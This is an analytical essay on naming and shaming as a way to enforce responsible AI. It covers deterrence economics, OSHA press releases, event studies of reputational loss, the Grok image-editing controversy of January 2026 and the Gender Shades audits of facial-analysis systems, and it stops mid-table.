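# Naming and Shaming as an Enforcement Tool for Responsible AI

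## What naming and shaming means and how it is supposed to change conduct

Naming and shaming means publicly identifying a company or person as responsible for bad conduct so that other people's reactions discourage it. Medieval authorities put offenders in the pillory, and a Pennsylvania court once had a convicted thief stand across from the courthouse wearing a sign describing the theft. Regulators now use milder versions on businesses. Tax agencies publish lists of debtors, food safety agencies post hygiene scores on restaurant doors, and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, issues press releases about employers that break its rules.

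Some people who want companies to build and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly hope that exposure will work on AI companies too, partly because binding rules on AI are recent and differ from place to place. *Shaming and Compliance*, Judith van Erp's survey of the research, reports the writer Jennifer Jacquet's view that shaming belongs where formal sanctions fail, above all against powerful actors whose conduct lies in a legal grey area. Large AI companies fit that description at least in part. Shaming is also cheap. *Regulatory Shaming*, by the legal scholar Sharon Yadin (2019), points out that a press release costs an agency almost nothing, while a criminal or administrative penalty takes investigations, hearings and often litigation. The saving shrinks, though, if the agency establishes its facts as carefully before a press release as before a fine.

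When an AI system does harm, its developer, its deployer or both may be at fault. A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system, and a deployer is one that puts an AI system to use. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program is its deployer, and the firm that trained the program is its developer. A company that runs a chatbot it built is both. The European Union's AI Act gives each role its own responsibilities, as Richards, Benn and Zilka note in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

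### Blame, facts, fines and warnings

Van Erp defines naming and shaming by its purpose: the publisher means to embarrass a guilty party into behaving better. Yadin quotes a wider definition from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, who in 1989 described shaming as any social process of expressing disapproval that is intended to produce, or does produce, remorse in the target or condemnation by others who learn of it. With companies, the condemnation is what matters. Yadin argues that a corporation cannot feel shame, and she takes this as a reason to think shaming more acceptable against companies than against individuals. It also means that a company can change only through what other people do to it or through the feelings of its executives.

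Plain transparency supplies facts without blame. Yadin gives the example of trans fat, which American rules require food makers to list on the label in grams per serving, leaving shoppers to judge the figure. If the regulator instead ranked manufacturers by trans fat and condemned those at the bottom for disregarding their customers' health, it would be shaming them. She proposes distinguishing the two by how much condemnation the publication contains. In practice the line is blurred, because a third party can add the condemnation later. Van Erp describes how food inspectorates published hygiene scores to help diners choose, and the media then used them to compile lists of "filthy restaurants". A neutral table of AI error rates could be turned into a similar list.

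The state sets the amount of a fine, and some legal scholars complain that a company can treat that amount as the price of breaking the rule. With naming, nobody sets the amount, and the loss depends on how customers, workers, investors and partners respond. Fisse, in *The Use of Publicity as a Criminal Sanction Against Business Corporations*, proposed formal publicity against offending companies to lower their prestige and bring on government intervention, rather than to inflict a monetary loss. Fines and naming often occur together, since announcing a fine also names the company.

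A warning that names nobody works differently from naming and shaming. It may protect the people who read it, but it gives no company a reason to behave better than its rivals. The health warning on a cigarette packet, for example, describes a danger common to all cigarettes and singles out no manufacturer. The AI equivalent is an alert that criminals are using cloned voices in telephone fraud.

### The forms that naming takes

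In an outside audit, people independent of a company test its product and publish the results, sometimes as a ranking. The audits of commercial facial analysis systems that named the sellers are a well-known example. An incident registry collects records of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It falls between reporting facts and assigning blame, because an entry may include a company's name without any judgment of its conduct.

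Under compelled disclosure, the law requires a company to report its own failures or risks. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice from computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker and publishes it after a fix or a deadline, so most of the pressure falls on the maker before publication. A blacklist, usually official, names parties and attaches to each entry a ban, a restriction or a warning against dealing with them. When an entry carries a ban, the audience only has to obey it, without forming an opinion of the company.

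Yadin adds a gentler variant, in which a regulator gives some firms a label or an award and leaves the others visibly without one.

### Whom publicity is meant to deter

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), a study of OSHA's press releases, distinguishes two effects of naming. Specific deterrence is the effect on the named party's later conduct, and general deterrence is the effect on other parties, who want to avoid being named themselves.

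The threat of being named can change conduct more than the naming itself does. In 2012 Slovenia introduced a policy of publishing the names of taxpayers who owed more than 5,000 euros. Van Erp reports that taxpayers cut their tax debts by 8.5 per cent before the first list appeared, in April 2013, but 96 per cent of the businesses on that list were also on the next one. This is partly because the firms that had not paid under threat were presumably the ones least able or least willing to pay, and another penalty might have failed with them too.

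Van Erp describes a further effect, moral education, in which a community teaches its members what it regards as wrong by condemning an act. This could matter in AI, where many standards of conduct are new. But their newness also makes shaming harder, because it works best where people already agree that the conduct does damage. Without that agreement, publicity may produce no condemnation.

Braithwaite argues that how the disapproval ends also matters. *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989) distinguishes shaming that allows a return to good standing from shaming that brands, a distinction he restated in *Shame and Modernity* (1993). Branding, which he calls stigmatization, creates outcasts. The label "criminal" drives out the offender's other identities, and bonds of respect break. Reintegrative shaming condemns the deed while respect for the offender continues, and apology and forgiveness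 then end the disapproval. He objects to branding on practical as well as moral grounds, because outcasts drift towards subcultures in which the offence looks normal. He has businesses in mind as well as street criminals, and *Shame and Pride Management* mentions business subcultures of resistance to environmental regulation.

There is some evidence that the distinction holds for organisations. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite's *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) compared Australian nursing homes by the attitude of their inspectors. Compliance improved significantly after visits from teams that believed in reintegrative shaming and dropped after visits from more stigmatizing teams. Results for tolerant and understanding teams were in between. The reintegrative approach had a stronger effect where home and inspectors depended on each other. This limits how far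 the finding extends to AI companies, because a developer may have that sort of relationship with a regulator or a large customer but not with a crowd on social media.

### The argument in five premises

The case for naming and shaming as a way to enforce responsible AI needs all of the following.

1. Somebody sees the conduct and pins it on the right party.
2. People able to impose a cost learn of it.
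3. The cost exceeds the gain from the conduct.
4. Reform is cheaper for the company than hiding, leaving or defying.
5. The naming is fair enough to be justified and believed.

Misconduct is hard to detect, even in well-documented fields. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, cite an estimate that only a third of frauds by large publicly traded corporations ever come to light, even though those companies have auditors. AI harm is also hard to attribute to the right party, because a system may combine one company's pre-trained model with open-source libraries and another company's settings. Scholars call this the problem of "many hands". Richards and colleagues also discuss incidents, including deepfakes, in which neither the developer nor the deployer is known, and they criticise social media companies for helping to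 obscure the perpetrators.

Publishing the facts does not ensure that they reach the people who matter. Van Erp breaks the process into naming, blaming, shaming and compliance, where "blaming" means that the information reaches an audience. The process often fails at this stage because the press ignores many announcements of smaller penalties. Yadin adds that the audience must agree with the message and act on it. A regulator that addresses a factory's employees when only environmental groups care about the offence has chosen the wrong audience. With AI, this mismatch may be inherent because the people harmed often have no dealings with the company and so no business to withdraw.

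### When the cost exceeds the gain

Economists who study law enforcement would write the premise about cost as an inequality. Let p be the chance of exposure, F the fine, R the reputational loss (what the named party loses because others treat it worse, apart from fines and damages) and G the gain from the conduct. A company that weighs only money has no reason to go ahead when

p(F + R) ≥ G

The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. In the textbook version, which FindLaw sets out, the state sets the expected fine equal to the harm rather than to the offender's gain. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the fine is $4,000. An offender who gains more than $1,000 will still commit the act. Those who name and shame usually want the conduct to stop altogether, so the expected penalty has to reach the gain. Fluet and Mungan (2020), in *Reputational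 versus Beckerian Sanctions*, use a condition of the same form, in which a convicted offender bears both a formal sanction and a reputational one.

A hypothetical example shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose a developer gains $10m by skipping safety tests, the chance of exposure is 0.2 and the fine F is $5m. Then F + R must come to $50m to offset the gain, so R must be $45m, nine times the fine. Now suppose the developer spends $1m on concealment, such as confidentiality agreements or missing logs, and cuts the chance of exposure to 0.05. With the same R, the expected penalty drops from $10m to $2.5m, and the developer ends up $6.5m ahead after paying for concealment.

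| Invented case | p | F | R | Spent on hiding | Violator's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest reputational loss | 0.2 | $5m | $20m | none | $5m |
| Loss just large enough | 0.2 | $5m | $45m | none | $0 |
| Same loss, with concealment | 0.05 | $5m | $45m | $1m | $6.5m |
| Loss needed to offset concealment | 0.05 | $5m | $175m | $1m | $0 |

Raising the chance of exposure lowers the required R more here than raising the fine does. In the second row, doubling the fine to $10m lowers the required R only from $45m to $40m, while doubling the chance of exposure to 0.4 lowers it to $20m.

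Fluet and Mungan's model implies that detection should matter even more than the inequality suggests. The inequality treats R as a fixed number, but in their model R is the gap between what outsiders think of a convicted party and what they think of a party with a clean record. When offenders are rarely exposed, a clean record is weak evidence of good conduct, so the gap narrows. To continue the invented case, if half the companies in an industry skip the tests and all of them learn to hide it, so that p falls from 0.2 to 0.05 across the industry, the model's formula cuts R from $45m to about $41.5m. This modest drop weakens deterrence further. Fluet and Mungan also show that in some circumstances the best policy combines a purely symbolic punishment with spending on detection, which closely resembles naming and shaming done well.

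It is doubtful that the inequality describes real managers well. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations in the nursing home sector and compared their answers with compliance records. They found partial support for the idea that a higher chance of detection goes with better compliance, but no support for a similar link with the certainty or severity of sanctions. The regulator had only a narrow range of sanctions, so the result may not carry over to a company facing a large loss. Still, managers' beliefs about p seem at least as good a target as the size of the penalty, and publicity can affect those beliefs. Johnson notes that news of one violation may lead other managers to think enforcement more likely than they had supposed.

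R is the least certain quantity in the inequality. Companies do acknowledge that AI can harm their reputations. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a paper on 1,901 AI incidents and corporate disclosures, reproduces an annual report from February 2025 in which a company told investors that issues with AI "may result in reputational harm and increased liability exposure". Such a sentence is easy to write and contains no figure, so it is weak evidence that the loss would be large. R may even be negative. Van Erp cites research in which misconduct by Wall Street investment banks attracted clients, who saw it as a sign of boldness.

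A field experiment on tax debtors in three US states, also in van Erp's survey, suggests that shaming becomes less effective when the stakes grow and R stays roughly constant. The researchers wrote to debtors and told some that their neighbours would receive details of the debt unless they paid. People who owed up to $2,500 responded by paying. Those who owed more did not, though some may simply have lacked the money.

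Fisse and Braithwaite's early study, *Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders* (1983), complicates this picture. It drew mainly on interviews at 17 transnational corporations that had gone through publicity crises over allegedly harmful conduct. Only a few of the crises had any financial impact, and only five ended in criminal convictions. On a narrow reading of the inequality, most of these companies had little reason to change. Yet every case produced some worthwhile reform, although many reforms were piecemeal. Executives described losses of corporate and personal prestige, poor morale, distraction from their work and humiliation in the witness box. If those harms count, R has to include whatever the people in charge would give up to avoid them. The evidence is limited because it rests largely on what executives told the interviewers and covers only companies that had already suffered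 a crisis. It therefore bears on specific deterrence and hardly at all on companies that were never named.

### Reform and its rivals

A company can respond to a high R without improving its conduct, most obviously by concealing it. Some firms improve their image but leave their conduct unchanged, which van Erp calls symbolic compliance. Shareholders can also weaken a penalty's effect on managers. In the model of Admati and colleagues, when fines rise, a corporation can restore its manager's incentive for profitable misconduct by giving the manager a larger equity stake or insurance against personal penalties. Their model concerns fines, but a corporation could probably offset a reputational loss that only lowers the share price in the same way. Personal disgrace is harder to insure against, which may be why prestige figured so heavily in the 1983 interviews.

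Once a company has been named, the initial damage to its reputation can no longer influence its decisions. The company can still be influenced by the chance to win back some of its reputation through reform and by the prospect of being named again. Permanent public stigma removes the first incentive, which gives Braithwaite's distinction an economic basis. Severe shaming can also take away the means of reform. Van Erp notes that compliance usually costs money, for training, staff or safer equipment, and that a firm whose clients and investors have left may be unable to pay for it.

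Naming and shaming can be unfair to companies. A retraction seldom repairs the harm of naming the wrong one, and van Erp concludes that shaming by regulators needs procedural safeguards like those around other kinds of enforcement. She also reports that legal scholars object to punishing a company twice for the same offence, through a fine and then a loss of reputation, and propose reducing the fine accordingly. Unfairness also makes shaming less effective. Audiences stop acting on a list they have learned to distrust, and false accusations weaken deterrence because a company that expects blame whatever it does has less to gain from behaving well.

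## Who makes a named company pay

A named company loses something only if people it depends on hear of its conduct and act on it. The best evidence that this happens comes from workplace safety in the United States. Johnson (*American Economic Review*, 2020) found that when OSHA named one employer, other employers nearby complied much better with safety rules.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

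OSHA inspects fewer than one in a hundred of the workplaces it regulates each year, and the law caps its fines. Until 2009 each regional office decided whether to publicise an inspection. In May of that year headquarters told all of them to issue a press release when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. Only about one inspection in a hundred reached that level. The offices sent these releases, which described the violations and the fine, to local newspapers and trade papers. David Michaels, who led the agency from 2009 to 2017, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

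The cutoff created a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 is probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but its name is more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA told only its own staff about the rule, so employers had no reason to negotiate penalties to just below the cutoff, and Johnson found no sign that inspectors had shifted penalties to one side of it. He then looked at OSHA's inspections over the next three years at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, attributes a sudden jump in the outcome at the cutoff to whatever changes there, in this case the publicity.

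Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near employers whose penalties were just above the cutoff than near employers just below it. But regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If nothing else changes at the cutoff, a press release reduced violations by 0.40 divided by 0.24, or about 1.7 per inspection. That would be a 73 per cent reduction from the average of 2.3 that inspectors otherwise found. Johnson's published estimates show that the effect shrinks with distance.

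| Other workplaces in the same industry within | Fewer violations per inspection | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| 10 km | 0.84 | 36% |
| 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

The 73 per cent figure is the most often quoted and the least precise. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, so the true fall could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all violations. The 50-kilometre estimate is smaller, but its interval is much narrower, at roughly 0.2 to 1.2.

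The direction of the effect is well supported. In the 2017 working paper, Johnson found no effect on workplaces in other industries, whose managers would not read the same trade papers. He also found no effect at arbitrary cutoffs, or around $40,000 before 2009 in the regions that did not yet use that figure. Serious violations fell along with trivial ones. OSHA also opened about half as many inspections in response to a death or serious accident near employers just above the cutoff, which suggests that workplaces became safer rather than merely preparing for inspections.

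The study's best-known finding is that one press release improves compliance as much as 210 inspections. Johnson explained the reasoning to a safety magazine. In the three years after a press release, OSHA makes about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and these find about 30 per cent fewer violations. According to earlier research, an ordinary inspection cuts later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 per cent. Multiplying 311 by 0.30 and dividing by 0.48 gives 194, and the published 210 presumably comes from unrounded inputs.

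The figure depends heavily on how far the effect reaches. In 2017 Johnson counted only the 20 or so inspections within five kilometres and got "at least 40", which he thought was too low even then. Press releases also don't replace inspections, because OSHA has to inspect a workplace and find serious violations before it has anything to publish.

Johnson's study is strong evidence that naming deters other employers, but only suggestive evidence that it deters the named employers themselves. Across 468 inspections, workplaces just above the cutoff had an estimated 1.4 fewer violations at their next inspections than those just below, against an average of about 2.5. When Johnson left out inspections prompted by a complaint, referral or accident, the difference fell to 0.64, which could easily be due to chance.

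Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubted the result when it appeared. He argued that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release, but the cutoff design largely addresses that objection. He also pointed out that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 penalty never gets a press release, although it may have the bigger problem. Any policy that names only those above a threshold has this limit. In *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*, a 2023 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, Johnson said that the Trump administration had cut the practice dramatically and recalled that press releases fell from a few dozen a month to four or five.

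### Workers as the audience

Managers who read that a neighbouring company has been named might improve safety because they fear how their own workers or customers would react if their company were named next. Or they might simply think a fine has become more likely, in which case the publicity only draws attention to ordinary enforcement.

Johnson tested one version of the explanation that companies comply because they fear fines. If managers read press releases to learn what OSHA was looking for, they should mainly fix the kinds of violation the releases described. Violations of those standards and of all other standards each fell by 0.22 per inspection, which he takes as evidence against this explanation. The evidence is not decisive, because violations of the publicised standards were rarer to begin with, so they fell by about 25 per cent and the others by about 15 per cent.

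The evidence about unions is more striking. A press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within ten kilometres in counties where unions were relatively strong, but had no effect in counties where they were weak. Johnson found a similar result when comparing states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues to the union that bargains for them. Violations fell by 1.69 per inspection in states without such laws and did not fall in states with them. The pattern held whether or not the workplace had a union. Non-union employers may improve conditions partly to keep their workers from forming a union.

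Johnson concludes that employers improved safety to avoid costly responses from workers, who can quit, ask for higher pay or demand repairs. But the cutoff does not rule out other explanations for this part of the argument. States with right-to-work laws differ from others in many ways, and Johnson mentions that they tend to have other policies that favour employers, so something besides those laws could explain part of the difference.

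The news also has to reach the audience. The effect was about three times as large where the dominant newspaper served few postal districts as where it served many, because small papers were more likely to cover an OSHA press release. In the same interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, Johnson described research by Jonas Heese of Harvard Business School and co-authors, who found that companies broke more regulations after a local newspaper closed.

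Business customers sometimes react too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about the manufacturer. The school also reports Michaels's account that company lawyers told him their clients feared a press release more than a fine. These are anecdotes, and Michaels had championed the policy, but they fit what executives told Fisse and Braithwaite in the 1980s.

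The workers in Johnson's study had a personal reason to care, because the unguarded machine could injure them. Few employees of AI companies are in danger from the systems they build. If their skills are scarce, they may have more bargaining power than poultry workers, but they would have to use it on behalf of strangers. The study shows that an audience with both a motive and some power can change the conduct of a whole local industry, but it doesn't show whether AI companies face such an audience.

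### How an event study measures a reputational loss

For companies with traded shares, economists can estimate the reputational loss more directly with an event study. This method is based on the idea that a share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn. If investors think that news of misconduct will drive customers away, the price falls at once. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) uses this method.

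1. Fix the day on which the public learned of the misconduct, and call it day 0.
2. Take the 260 trading days up to two days before the news and estimate how the share normally moves with the market. This gives two numbers: α, the share's average daily drift, and β, its sensitivity to the market.
3. For each day around the news, subtract the normal return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return: AR = R − (α + β × Rm), where R is the return on the share and Rm is the return on the market.
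4. Average the abnormal returns of all the companies studied and add them up over a short window, such as the day before the news to the day after. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return.
5. Compare the result with its variation across companies, to judge whether chance could have produced it.
6. Convert it into money and subtract the fine and any compensation. What remains is the reputational loss.

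Suppose a bank worth £10bn has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day a regulator announces that it broke the rules, the market falls by 1 per cent and the bank's shares fall by 4 per cent. The normal return would have been −1.2 per cent, so the abnormal return is −2.8 per cent, or £280m. If the fine is £20m and the compensation £30m, the remaining £230m is the reputational loss.

The method measures how investors expect customers and others to react, and investors can be wrong. If the news leaked earlier, the price has already moved and the measured loss is too small. This is a problem in American cases, where an investigation, charges, a penalty and private lawsuits may become public one after another over several years.

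Armour and colleagues found a cleaner setting in the United Kingdom. Between 2001 and early 2011, the Financial Services Authority, then the financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange normally made a single announcement about each case, when it was over, and included the penalty. Shareholder lawsuits were very rare. The researchers began with 341 announcements, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases in which news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else had happened to the company, which left 40.

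On average, these companies lost 1.68 per cent of their market value around the announcement. Fines came to 0.15 per cent of market value and compensation to 0.12 per cent, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41 per cent. The often repeated claim that reputational losses are nine times the size of fines comes from these figures. The reputational loss was about five times the size of fines and compensation together, and it had no clear relation to the size of the penalty.

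### When outsiders bear the harm

The results behind the average differed sharply depending on who was harmed. In 26 cases the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable mortgage policies or publishing misleading advertisements. In the other 14, the harm fell on people who had no dealings with the company, which economists call third-party harm. Most of these cases involved failures to follow anti-money-laundering rules or to report share transactions.

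| Average, as a share of market value | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Share price reaction | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | none |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | none detected |

Companies that harmed third parties paid larger fines relative to their size, but their shares did not fall, and the small rise in the table is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Armour and colleagues attribute this to self-interest. A customer who learns that a bank cheats customers will demand better terms or go elsewhere, while one who learns that it handled a dictator's money has lost nothing and can carry on as before.

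They considered a rival explanation, that the share price fell because the company had to give up a profitable bad practice. If so, the loss should have been larger for misconduct that had clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, than for misconduct that had not, such as careless handling of customers' data. They found no such difference.

Fourteen cases are too few to prove that the loss is zero. Given the spread of the results, the true reaction to third-party harm could be anywhere from a fall of about 2 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. Armour and colleagues still found no loss when they put back the cases they had excluded, for a total of up to 23 third-party cases.

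Research on pollution points the same way with far more cases. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' share prices fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, and that companies facing larger penalties lost more. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that it is mainly the law, rather than reputation, that disciplines polluters. A summary by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, reports that the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. It adds that earlier work by the same economists attributed more than 90 per cent of the cost of committing fraud, whose victims are people the company trades with, to lost reputation.

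*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the earlier analysis and confirmed its result, then applied the same method to more recent violations and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell less after the recent violations than after the earlier ones, and mean legal penalties were higher in absolute terms but smaller relative to company value. If polluters suffer no reputational penalty and fines have not kept pace with company value, deterrence has probably weakened, even though environmental concern is more prominent than it was in the 1980s.

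In the first section's inequality, R, the reputational loss, may therefore be close to zero when the victims are outsiders. The developer in that section's invented example, who gained $10m and faced a one-in-five chance of exposure, would then have to expect a fine of $50m rather than $5m to be deterred. Armour, Mayer and Polo, writing on the economic research website VoxEU, also concluded that legal penalties should be much larger for wrongs against third parties.

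### Share prices after AI failures

AI systems can harm both a developer's customers and other people. A hospital whose diagnostic program misses tumours is a customer, and so is a subscriber who receives false legal advice from a chatbot. A woman whose photograph someone turns into a sexual image usually is not, and neither is a job applicant whom a biased screening tool rejects. If AI companies resemble banks and polluters, inaccurate products should cost a developer more than unfair ones, because inaccuracy more often harms paying customers. Unfairness could still be expensive if it brought lawsuits or customers objected to it on principle.

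Event studies of AI failures are few, and some are too small to rely on. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms*, studied five US companies and found an average short-term loss of 21.04 per cent, about eight times the loss of the British companies that had harmed their customers or investors. A single collapse can produce such an average in a sample of five. If one company lost 85 per cent of its value for any reason and the other four lost 5 per cent each, the mean would be 21 per cent. For the financial industry as a whole, the study found a loss of only 0.13 per cent over three days. Durongkadej and colleagues also report that financial companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower cash flow than those without, but companies already in trouble may be more prone to incidents.

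The losses from an AI failure may also fall on the companies that use the product. Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When AI ethics fail and trigger negative spillovers on customer firms*, using an event study and fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a technique for finding which combinations of conditions go together with an outcome. They conclude that ethical failures in AI harm customer firms.

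Third parties harmed by an unfair system may have no business to withdraw from its developer, but a deployer does. If investors mark down a deployer because its supplier behaved badly, the deployer has a financial reason to demand better or to change suppliers, much as Starbucks dropped the flavouring manufacturer. This pressure would be weaker where a deployer cannot easily switch, for instance because it has built its own software around one developer's model. Punishing a deployer for something it did not control may also be unfair.

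### Grok's image tool

xAI's changes to Grok in January 2026 are a hard case because most of the victims were outsiders and xAI had no publicly traded shares at the time whose price could fall. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the chatbot Grok and also owned X, the social network where many people used it. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, and an international outcry followed.

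| Date in January 2026 | Governments | xAI and X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, makes urgent contact with the company | |
| 9 | | Limits Grok's image tool on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California's attorney general announces an investigation | Announces that the Grok account on X will no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it will block the generation of such images where they are illegal |
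| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation | |

Shame alone seems to have achieved little in the first days. Musk dismissed the British government's criticism as an excuse for censorship. The first change, on 9 January, still let anyone who paid use the tool, and the British prime minister's office called it insulting to victims. A more substantial change came five days later, after two countries had cut off access and Ofcom had begun a procedure that can lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue.

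The order of events cannot show whether shame or legal risk moved X, because the outcry and the legal threat grew together. The terms of the second change are more informative. X faced much the same condemnation everywhere but blocked the generation of revealing images of real people only where the law forbade them, so legal risk better explains that part of the change. The ban on editing photographs applied to all users in all countries, which went further than the company's narrow approach to the law required. Shame may explain some of that difference, as may the convenience of a single rule or the expectation that more governments would act.

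Publicity was still necessary. Regulators opened their investigations after the images had become international news, though some already had the powers they used. The outcry on behalf of people who weren't subscribers, and so couldn't put pressure on the company by cancelling, gave regulators a reason to use those powers quickly.

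## Public audits and rankings of AI companies

Anyone on X in January 2026 could see what Grok was doing to photographs of women. Most faults in AI systems are harder to notice. A woman mislabeled by a face analysis program may never learn of the mistake, and if she does, she cannot tell from one case whether the program fails more often on people like her. To find out, somebody has to run the same test on many people and, ideally, on several companies' products. Outsiders now run such tests and publish the results, naming the companies.

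### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. The programs were sold to software makers by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The existing test photo collections that the researchers examined showed mostly light-skinned people, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as darker skin.

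The researchers ran the test in April and May 2017. Microsoft's program mislabelled 6.3 per cent of all the faces, Face++ 10.0 per cent and IBM's 12.1 per cent. But the programs mislabelled between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained this gap, so the researchers looked at the South African portraits alone, which were about as sharp as the European ones. In that group, Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but mislabelled 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women.

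On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the companies the paper with the company names removed. The names became public seven weeks later, on 9 February 2018, when the *New York Times* reported the results. This advance notice resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure in computer security, applied to bias instead of security flaws.

For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs through the three companies' current programs on 21 August 2018 to measure what had changed. They also tested Amazon and the small face recognition firm Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered. Nobody had shared the photographs with any company in the meantime.

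| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the paper, and performance improved most for the group the audit had found to be worst served. IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. IBM was fastest, releasing its new version 66 days after the notice and two weeks after the newspaper story. It had probably started work before it was publicly named, so the prospect of being named may have mattered as much as the naming, as it did for Slovenia's tax debtors.

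### How much of the improvement was due to naming

The researchers did not choose which companies to name at random. Buolamwini and Gebru chose theirs partly for their market share. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police forces were using its technology, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit. Amazon also faced criticism from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which reported in 2018 that the company's program had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon responded by defending the technology.

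The bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Their error rates might have been 50 per cent that year and fallen as fast as IBM's. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Amazon and Microsoft. The collection includes about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error for Amazon's figure is about five or six percentage points, far less than that difference.

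The timing and the companies' own announcements make a fairly strong case for specific deterrence, the effect on the party named. The evidence for general deterrence, the effect on others, is much weaker. Six months after a national newspaper reported the test, Amazon's and Kairos's programs still failed darker-skinned women about as often as the named companies' programs had in 2017. Employers near a workplace that OSHA had publicised, by contrast, did respond. One likely reason is that they could expect OSHA to keep inspecting, while a company that read about an academic paper had little reason to expect another one about itself.

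A rival explanation is that companies fix what their customers want fixed, whoever complains. The GDELT Project's *Does 'Name And Shame' Really Work For Fighting AI Bias* argues that naming works where a company sees valuable new customers in the fix, or where the fix suits its biggest customers, such as police and intelligence agencies, and that the rest is "simple economics". The three companies' results are compatible with this. Correcting their mistakes on darker-skinned women was cheap and also cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, which any buyer would welcome.

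But the same customers existed in 2017, when the programs were failing a third of darker-skinned women. If commercial incentives were enough to prompt a fix, something had kept the companies from acting on them. Perhaps the companies did not know about the problem because they had tested on photographs of mostly light-skinned people. In that case the audit worked by informing them, and a private letter might have worked as well. Or perhaps they knew but gave the problem low priority until they appeared beside rivals in the same table. Raji and Buolamwini favour a version of this second account. They argue that naming several competitors at once puts pressure on each to keep up with the others, whereas earlier audits had often hidden the sellers' names or picked a single target. The evidence does not show which account is right. Because the companies had a commercial reason to fix these faults,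 the case is also weak evidence about faults that a company would lose money or customers by repairing.

### The task that the auditors had tested

A second follow-up supplied part of the missing comparison, because Amazon had also been named by then. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of lighter or darker skin and male or female, with ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each person. In October 2019 the researchers tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. They also tested other tasks, including guessing a person's age to within eight years. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest accuracy among the four groups.

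| Company | Male or female | Age | Identifying the celebrity | Detecting a smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, named in 2018 | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 | 8.02 |
| Amazon, named in 2019 | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 | 9.75 |
| Clarifai, not named | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 | 3.00 |

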